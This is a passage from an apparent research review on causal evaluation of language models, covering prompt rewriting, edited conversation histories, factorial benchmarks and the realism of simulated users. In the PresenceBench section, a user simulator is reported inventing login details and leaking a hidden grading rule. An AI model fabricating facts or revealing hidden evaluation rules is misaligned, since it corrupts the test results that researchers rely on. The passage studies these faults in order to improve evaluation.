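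### Rewriting twice

A language model used to edit a prompt may make improvements that nobody asked for. If a researcher asks it to make the spreadsheet user's complaint sound calm, it might also correct the grammar and explain the problem more clearly. The new version could then get better replies for reasons unrelated to calmness.

*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to rewrite the text twice. Let Re(x, 0) be a calm version of prompt x and Re(x, 1) a frustrated one. For a prompt that was frustrated to begin with, the estimated effect of frustration is

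f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0)),

where f is the grade of the model's reply. This compares the calm version with a version that the language model made calm and then frustrated again. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so they should both have its tidier grammar. The unwanted changes cancel only on average, and only if the two rewrites introduce similar ones. *RATE* uses the method on replies, to study the reward models that score them during training, but the same logic applies to prompts.

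### Editing the earlier replies

Changing the earlier replies while keeping the user's messages could help show whether a new model fails the spreadsheet task because the problem is hard or because the old formulas mislead it.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation history by editing it in 350 real conversations, 200 from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced histories. GPT-5 then compared the replies for quality and for staying on topic.

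| History the model received | Models with comparable quality | Models equally on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" here includes small but significant losses. Even so, models often needed surprisingly little of the history, partly because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that made sense on their own.

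The title refers to a model's own words, but in the main experiment the earlier replies came from whichever chatbot the user had talked to. Huang and colleagues also tested each model with its own earlier replies, and two of the four models then did better with placeholders than with the full history. But the user's messages still came from the log, so the user might complain about a mistake that the new model hadn't made. Eloundou and colleagues had avoided this problem by studying only first messages, since a different first reply could have led the user to write something else.

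Old replies can also do harm. In one conversation, a user received code for a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting that was right for UMAP but caused a bug in the t-SNE code. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and a language model labeled 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%) as showing it.

To check whether long histories were to blame in general, Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it seems, because the judge was looking for mistakes carried over from earlier replies, and those replies were gone. They also don't report how often the problem would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

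The replacement text was so odd that GPT-5.2 apologised in one reply for its earlier "unrelated garbage text". In related work, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that artificial insertions into a model's written reasoning can understate or distort the influence of the original text.

A test with known answers gives firmer support. Huang and colleagues used 103 mathematics problems that other researchers had split across several messages. Models do worse when a problem is split this way than when they receive it all at once, and removing their earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy.

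### From one prompt to many

An edit can show a cause for a particular prompt, but CHIVE's results can't be used to estimate an average effect over all use, because it investigates prompts that drew odd replies and then keeps the clearest cases. Most edits also apply to few prompts. If one prompt in a thousand contained a function like randomNum, and renaming the parameters always prevented the mistake in 83% of replies to those prompts, the rate over all prompts would fall by 0.083 percentage points.

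To estimate an average effect, a researcher has to make the same edit to a random sample of prompts. Eloundou and colleagues did this with users' names. ChatGPT can store a name separately from the conversation, so they could change it without altering the user's message. Across random English prompts, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of replies showed a harmful gender stereotype, after allowing for random variation. The rate varied by task, and for story writing it was above 2% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results cover only the effect of the name. Men and women may also differ in what they ask and how they write, and swapping names doesn't capture those differences.

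Rare behaviour is hard to study this way. CHIVE requires a behaviour to appear in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt. If a behaviour appeared in 1% of replies and an edit halved that rate, a researcher would need about 4,700 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Some factors can't be set by a local edit. A researcher can delete "I'm sick of this" from a prompt, but the user may still be frustrated because two formulas have already failed. Making the problem easier would change the task. The user's skill affects which problem they bring, what they include in the prompt and whether they notice a mistake in the reply.

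Epidemiologists have a similar dispute about obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes the argument that "the effect of obesity" is too vague, because losing weight through exercise may affect mortality differently from losing it through liposuction, and objects that this standard would stop researchers from treating obesity as a cause at all. For prompts, a narrower question is often enough. A developer who learns that removing an angry sentence improves the replies can act on that without knowing the effect of frustration in general.

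An edited prompt can't show what the user would have written next. A skilled user might spot a wrong formula and correct it, while a beginner might paste it into a spreadsheet. To study that difference, a researcher needs a real person or a simulated user to continue the conversation.

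## Can designed scenarios and simulated users supply the missing control?

Researchers who write a whole scenario can set factors that they couldn't change by editing a real prompt, such as whether a person seeking help is suicidal. If a language model then plays that person, the researchers can also see how the conversation continues. But these conversations support conclusions about real users only if the simulated user reacts as a real one would.

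### Setting several factors at once

In the earlier debugging example, frustrated users mostly brought bugs and calm users mostly brought writing tasks. A factorial design breaks that link by using planned combinations of the factors, usually the same number of times each. Suppose researchers wrote 100 prompts for each combination of mood and task and got these (invented) pass rates:

| | Calm | Frustrated | Effect of frustration |
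|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Debugging | 50% | 30% | −20 |

A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the values of the other factors. For frustration it is (0 − 20)/2 = −10 points, and for debugging it is (−30 − 50)/2 = −40 points. The type of task can't confound the effect of mood, because both moods now come with the same mix of tasks.

The average effect of −10 points describes neither kind of task well, because the two factors interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures an interaction as the actual result minus the result expected if the separate effects were added. The pass rate for calm writing is 80%. Frustration alone doesn't change it and debugging alone lowers it by 30 points, so the expected rate for frustrated debugging is 50%. The actual rate is 30%, so the interaction is −20 points. A developer would learn to look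 specifically at frustrated users who are debugging.

All 400 prompts help to estimate each main effect. With pass rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points for a main effect and 20 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many prompts.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, as many as WildBench has tasks. Researchers can save work by running only some of them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five features of small language models using 16 of the 32 combinations. It coded each feature as +1 when on and −1 when off, and kept the combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. This separates the five main effects and ten pairwise interactions from one another. But in these combinations, each feature's code equals the product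 of the other four, so each main effect is mixed with a four-way interaction. The results are easy to interpret only if such interactions are small.

### K-Bench

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) applies a factorial design to mental-health conversations. It crosses the 16 possible combinations of four risks (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse) with three levels of how coherently the patient thinks, which gives 48 cells. Each cell has 300 patient descriptions, or vignettes, for a total of 14,400. A vignette has up to 122 variables, including past trauma, sources of support and willingness to seek help. The design fully crosses only the four risks and coherence, because crossing all 122 variables would be impossible.

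The benchmark uses 200 vignettes. GPT-4o plays the patient for up to 20 turns and also grades the tested model's replies. GPT-4o's grades matched the consensus of clinicians on 94.2% of the items compared.

The 200 vignettes are not spread evenly across the full grid, since one fifth of them (40) have no active risk, compared with one sixteenth of the grid. An even spread would still put only about four in each cell. Comparisons between kinds of patient could therefore still mix the effect of a risk with other differences between the vignettes.

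The measured differences are small. Averaged over 125 model configurations, the overall score was 96.89 out of 100 for patients with one risk and 96.40 for patients with four. It was 96.81 for low-severity cases and 96.38 for cases of imminent danger. Vowels and colleagues report these gaps but do not claim that every model gets worse as cases get harder, and 37 of the 125 configurations did not score lower with four risks than with one.

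The half-point difference may also understate the difficulty of handling four risks. With several risks to explore, a conversation can reach its 20-turn limit before the model gets to safety planning. The score leaves out items the conversation didn't reach, so the model loses no points for them.

K-Bench gives clearer evidence about the instructions a developer writes for a model. Vowels and colleagues ran the same vignettes with a minimal instruction to be helpful and with a longer therapeutic one. Across 61 matched pairs, the therapeutic instruction raised the score for handling risk in 24 and lowered it in 37, with an average change of +0.11 points. It improved one weak model, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, by 17.91 points. Because the vignettes were the same, differences between the patients can't explain these changes, but the simulated patient's messages still vary with the model's replies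 and from run to run.

The evidence that the simulated patients are realistic is much weaker. Vowels and colleagues compared the patients' messages with 50 voice conversations between real people and a chatbot called Amanda. The studies behind those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covers only simulated patients without risk and provides no evidence that suicidal ones disclose danger as real patients would. The simulated patients also follow rules about what to reveal at each turn. This makes the conversations comparable, but a real person might reveal more to a chatbot that listens well.

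### PresenceBench

Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, tested whether models help people better when they receive a description of the person's current state. The description gives percentages for readiness, flow (meaning focus) and stability, in a format developed by the team's company, Area 2 AI. The test has five versions, or arms, of each scenario:

| Arm | What the model receives about the user |
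|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| State | The correct percentages |
| Wrong state | Percentages for a different state |
| State with policy | The correct percentages and instructions based on them |
| Wrong state with policy | Percentages and instructions for a different state |

"Correct" means the state the designers assigned to the scenario. Comparing the state arm with the baseline tests whether the description helps, and comparing it with the wrong-state arm tests whether the percentages have to be correct. Without the wrong-state arm, any benefit of having more text in the prompt could be mistaken for sensitivity to the user.

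People chose between pairs of replies from four models. A win for the condition being tested counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so an average of 0.5 means no preference. Each model had two comparisons with the baseline. All eight averages were above 0.5, and three had 95% intervals that excluded 0.5. When the correct state was compared with the wrong state, every interval included 0.5. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, scored 0.717 with the correct state against the baseline but 0.500 against the wrong state.

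This doesn't show that the percentages are useless, because each comparison had only about 30 pairs per model, and the interval around Claude's 0.500 runs from 0.333 to 0.650. The description also includes an instruction to adapt the response to the user's state, and no arm has that instruction without the percentages. The instruction alone may explain the benefit, just as rewording alone can explain the apparent effect of an edited prompt. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call the study exploratory and plan to add the missing arm.

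Most of the scenarios used fixed user messages, but six used a user simulator with its own private facts. An audit found that the simulator had invented login details and a timestamp, and had openly mentioned the hidden rule for checking answers. This failed a standard the team had set in advance, so they stopped treating measures such as the number of turns to a solution as results. They kept people's preferences from those conversations, which make up 120 of the 599 rated pairs. Without those pairs, the number of comparisons with the baseline whose interval excludes 0.5 falls from three to two.

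The study also changed only what the model was told about the user. In the fixed scenarios, depleted and energetic users sent identical messages. The results therefore show how models use a report of someone's state, but not how they respond to a person who is actually tired.

### When a label contains the outcome

Conversation logs might make simulated users more realistic. A language model can read each finished conversation and label it, for example as "user ends frustrated". Researchers can then train a simulator to write the user's messages when given the label, and request a frustrated user to test a new chatbot.

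Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that this approach confuses the user's own tendencies with the effects of the chatbot in the log. If the old chatbot gave useless answers, it caused much of the frustration. A simulator trained on those conversations will produce angry replies even to a new chatbot that answers perfectly, because the label sets how the conversation has to end. They call this look-ahead bias.

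Their example is a shop assistant that can recommend one of two items. Customers buy item 1 in 80% of cases and item 0 in 20%. The logged assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A simulator trained on outcome labels learns that half of all customers are buyers, so it starts half of its simulated customers with the label "buys" and the other half with "leaves". An assistant that always recommends item 1 would really sell to 80% of customers, and one that always recommends item 0 would sell to only 20%. Both get 50% in simulation, so the test can't distinguish the best assistant from the worst.

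Their first theorem gives the size of the error for any conversation. Let uₜ be the user's message at turn t, aₜ the chatbot's reply, hₜ₋₁ everything before that turn, and z the label. Write P_log for probabilities in conversations with the logged chatbot. For a complete conversation τ,

P_sim(τ) / P_true(τ) = E[ ∏ₜ P_log(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / P_log(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average E is over the labels that τ might receive. Each fraction compares the probability of the label just before the chatbot's reply with its probability just after. If replies never change the probability of the label, every fraction is 1 and the simulator is unbiased. In the shop, recommending item 1 raises the probability of "buys" from 0.5 to 0.8. The simulator therefore produces purchases at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times their true rate, and 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Collecting more conversations with the same assistant would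 not remove the error, because it comes from the label.

A researcher might hope to correct the simulated conversations by weighting them, as Chatbot Arena does with its uneven pairs of models. The second theorem concerns these weights. At each turn, the weight needed is

ρₜ = P_new(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z) / P_sim(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z),

the probability of the user's message with the new chatbot divided by its probability in the simulator. The weight for the user's side of a conversation, W_T, is the product of these over all T turns. Its variance is

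Var(W_T) = Σₜ E[W²ₜ₋₁ Vₜ],

where Vₜ is the variance of ρₜ. If Vₜ is at least some positive number η at every turn, then

Var(W_T) ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1.

The mismatches multiply from turn to turn, so a few long conversations get enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this controllability collapse.

Another of their examples shows where the mismatch comes from. Half of users make request A and half make request B. The logged chatbot satisfies everyone who asks for A and half of those who ask for B, so two thirds of its satisfied users asked for A. A stricter new chatbot satisfies 50% of those who ask for A and 10% of those who ask for B, so five sixths of its satisfied users asked for A. The simulator, told to play a satisfied user, still produces request A two thirds of the time. The weights are (5/6)/(2/3) = 1.25 for A and (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5 for B, with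 a variance of 0.125. If every turn had a mismatch this large, the variance would be at least 0.8 after five turns and 9.5 after twenty.

The theorem assumes a mismatch at every turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that any new chatbot guarantees one, which seems too strong, since a new chatbot could differ from the old one only in ways unrelated to the label. But they did find that instability grew with conversation length when they measured the variance in the total number of words users wrote in conversations about buying shoes. With the usual kind of simulator, the variance was 1.76 times that of real users in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six or more turns. This pattern fits the theorem, although word counts measure the weights only indirectly.

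### Setting traits and reactions in advance

Researchers can give the simulator only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as the user's goal or experience with computers. The chatbot's replies can't change these traits, so every fraction in the first theorem equals 1. Researchers can also give the simulated user a state, such as its current mood, and update it at every turn using only the conversation so far. The user's patience can then fall after a useless answer and recover after a good one. Describing the new chatbot to the simulator during training can also help, if researchers know enough about the chatbot.

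Tennenholtz and colleagues combine fixed traits with changing states. The researcher chooses a starting mood z₀ and a profile c, which determines how strongly the user reacts. At each turn the simulator draws a new state and then a message:

zₜ from P(zₜ | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, c), then uₜ from P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, zₜ).

The researcher can no longer guarantee that the user will become frustrated. This is an advantage for a causal stress test, because the test is supposed to measure whether frustration appears.

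They tested this on four shopping assistants that were not used in training the simulator, with 500 simulated conversations for each. The table shows how often frustration emerged.

| Assistant | Real users | Label "ends frustrated" | Average profile | Low-patience profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert (verbose, dry) | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Efficient Matchmaker (very terse) | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
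| Enthusiastic Rambler (distracted) | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic Listener (validating) | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the outcome label, about three quarters of simulated users became frustrated whatever the assistant did, and the gentlest assistant had the highest frustration rate. The low-patience profile instead revealed large differences between assistants that would barely appear with ordinary users.

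The average profile came close to the rates for real users, which is good evidence for the method. The low-patience profile can't be checked this way, because the data don't include a group of real users known to be impatient. Under its rules, verbosity and repeated misunderstandings wear down the user's patience, so the verbose Domain Expert was bound to do badly to some extent. Different rules might produce a different ranking.

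Removing look-ahead bias doesn't make a simulator realistic in every respect. In a sample of WildChat, real conversations averaged 4.31 turns, compared with 7.37 for a simulator trained on summaries of complete conversations and 4.78 for one that updated its state turn by turn. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, compared with 28.7% for the first simulator and 30.2% for the second, so updating turn by turn made little difference to refinement.

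Traits fixed before the conversation are also hard to find. WildChat didn't record any, and Tennenholtz and colleagues had a language model infer users' cognitive profiles from whole conversations, which could reintroduce look-ahead bias. A questionnaire before the conversation would avoid this.

### How an experiment can change the imagined user

Even when a researcher fixes a trait in advance, most of the user remains unspecified, and the simulator has to fill in the rest. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that it infers some of these details from the thing the researcher is varying. They imagine testing two health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man, where one coach uses technical language about exercise and the other speaks generally. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active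 man with the other, so that the user changes along with the coach.

In a real experiment, people's attributes X are the same on average whichever coach they get. If L is what the researcher specified (here, age and sex), the average outcome with coach a is

Σ_X E[Y | a, X, L] P(X | L).

In the simulated experiment it becomes

Σ_X E[Y | a, X, L] P(X | a, L).

The last term now depends on the coach. Suppose athletes rate any coach 5 out of 10 and other people rate any coach 8. If the simulated user is an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and 20% of conversations with the other coach, the technical coach's average rating is 5.6 and the other's is 7.4. The technical coach seems 1.8 points worse, although every user would give both coaches the same rating.

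Lin, Yun and colleagues detect such shifts with a method from epidemiology called a negative control. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about something that the intervention could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two versions of the experiment, the imagined users differ as well. They measure the difference with the total variation distance,

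TVD = ½ Σ_Z |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|,

where Z is the answer and A is the version. It is 0 when the answers have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Asking the simulated men whether they had ever trained as athletes would give 0.6 in the example, because 80% would say yes in one version and 20% in the other.

Chance alone produces some distance. With 30 conversations per version and a yes-or-no question that divides users evenly, the expected distance is about 0.10 even if the simulator never changes the user. The distance also depends on which question is asked. A question about race may miss a shift in fitness, and a political opinion might really change after someone hears a persuasive statement.

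In one set of experiments, simulated users either answered survey questions after a leading statement or discussed a book or film with an assistant that praised or criticised it. With most of the models tested, the simulated user shifted noticeably. Two older, smaller models showed very little shift in the film test, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what kind of person would fit the conversation.

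Their remedy is to describe the simulated user in more detail. They ask the simulated user about another attribute in both versions of the experiment, choose one of the answers at random, and add it to both descriptions. They repeat this until the distance is small enough or they run out of budget. In the survey test, adding general facts such as region, income and education at first made the shift worse for several models. Adding religion and then answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. For the health coaches, specifying how often the man exercises would probably help more than specifying his income.

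The estimated effects usually settled after a few rounds, but for some models, mainly GPT-OSS-20B, the shift hardly shrank. A stable estimate can still be wrong. The method makes the two groups of imagined users more alike, but Lin, Yun and colleagues did not set out to test whether the resulting effect matches the one in real people.

### How different are simulated users from real ones?

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 simulators with WildChat users on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described how each user made requests, reacted to replies, gave background information and expressed themselves. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each group occurred among real and simulated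 users.

| Users compared with WildChat users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other WildChat users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users about nine times as much as real users differed from one another on coding, and about twenty times as much on writing. Mixing simulators with different habits came closer to real users than using either alone. Part of the gap may come from the models involved. The real users had talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a newer Qwen model, and real people might also have behaved differently with that model.

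When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of users' messages instead of descriptions of their behaviour, every simulator seemed close to real users, because the messages shared topics and vocabulary. This is a reason to be cautious about the realism check in K-Bench, which compared short pieces of patients' text.

Instructions alone may not make simulated users resemble real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Asking for shorter messages and providing real examples changed averages like these, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Training the simulator further worked better.

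Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulators with people on customer-service tasks. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, the comparison covered 31 simulators, 451 people and 165 tasks. The survey also reports that many simulators were so polite and forgiving that they created an "easy mode" for the assistant. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that the simulated customer in this kind of test can't decide that the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

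A causal test depends less on how often a simulated user complains than on whether it complains more when something goes wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) separated these two questions using about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which a chatbot either challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. The table shows how often the user's next message disputed what the chatbot had said or insisted on the user's own view.

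| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

A simulator that pushed back 14% of the time, whether or not it was challenged, would almost exactly match the average for real users but show no effect of being challenged. Claude Opus 5.5 does react to a challenge, but it pushes back far more often than real users do.

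As a simulated user, GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed the user's belief, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if the belief was correct and 58.1% if it was wrong, so it often argued against the view it was supposed to hold. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time. In a test of whether a chatbot gives in to pressure, such a simulator would apply pressure mostly when the chatbot had made a mistake, so giving in would often be the right response. Showing Luna examples of real users' reactions brought its overall pushback rate closer to theirs but did not make it more sensitive to being challenged.

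The exact size of the gap is less certain. After a challenge, Luna often wrote something like "I meant...", which the main analysis did not count as pushback. Counting about half of those messages as pushback would shrink the gap from 12 points to about 5. Huang also could not assign challenges at random, so the real users' difference of 12.3 points may partly reflect what they were discussing.

### Calibrating simulators on real logs

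Developers can also adjust a simulator until assistants succeed with it as often as they do with people. A common way to measure the match is to group tasks by difficulty, find the gap between the two success rates in each group, and average the gaps. On customer-service tasks, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an average gap of about 7 percentage points for its trained simulator and 19 for GPT-5.5 playing the user.

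A simulated user must do more than sound human to achieve this. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) trained a system called CUE on about 170,000 conversations, including samples from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. CUE condenses a user's behaviour in a conversation into a list of numbers, then turns these into instructions that any language model can follow to play a similar user. They tested it on 483 conversations in which people had worked on customer-service tasks with GPT-5.2, which succeeded 61% of the time.

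When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the user, the success rate was off by 21 points without CUE and 12 points with it. Two other methods made Gemini's messages sound more human but raised the error to 32 and 34 points. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the error was 9 points with or without CUE, and with the small Llama 3.1 8B, CUE raised it from 21 to 35. A developer would therefore have to recheck the calibration for each model that plays the user.

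CUE reads the whole finished conversation, so its instructions could hint at the outcome, as the labels in the shop example did. Training discourages this but can't rule it out. Simulated users that CUE generated without reading the matching conversation had similar errors, so leaked outcomes probably don't explain the results. The larger limitation is that Kantharuban and Mueller did not test whether the simulated users would rank several assistants as people do. The shop simulator also matched the logged assistant's success rate exactly, and failed only when a new assistant replaced the logged one.

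Existing quality checks can miss faults that would distort such a ranking. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator. One made it treat a user's annoyance with the original assistant as a permanent trait, the problem that Tennenholtz and colleagues had described. Of four earlier sets of quality checks, two caught six of the faults, one caught five and one caught none. All four missed a simulator that favoured a particular assistant, even though this changed the assistants' scores and ranks. Zhou and colleagues' new set of checks caught all ten faults, but they had designed it in response to the gaps they found, so faults that nobody planted would be a harder test.
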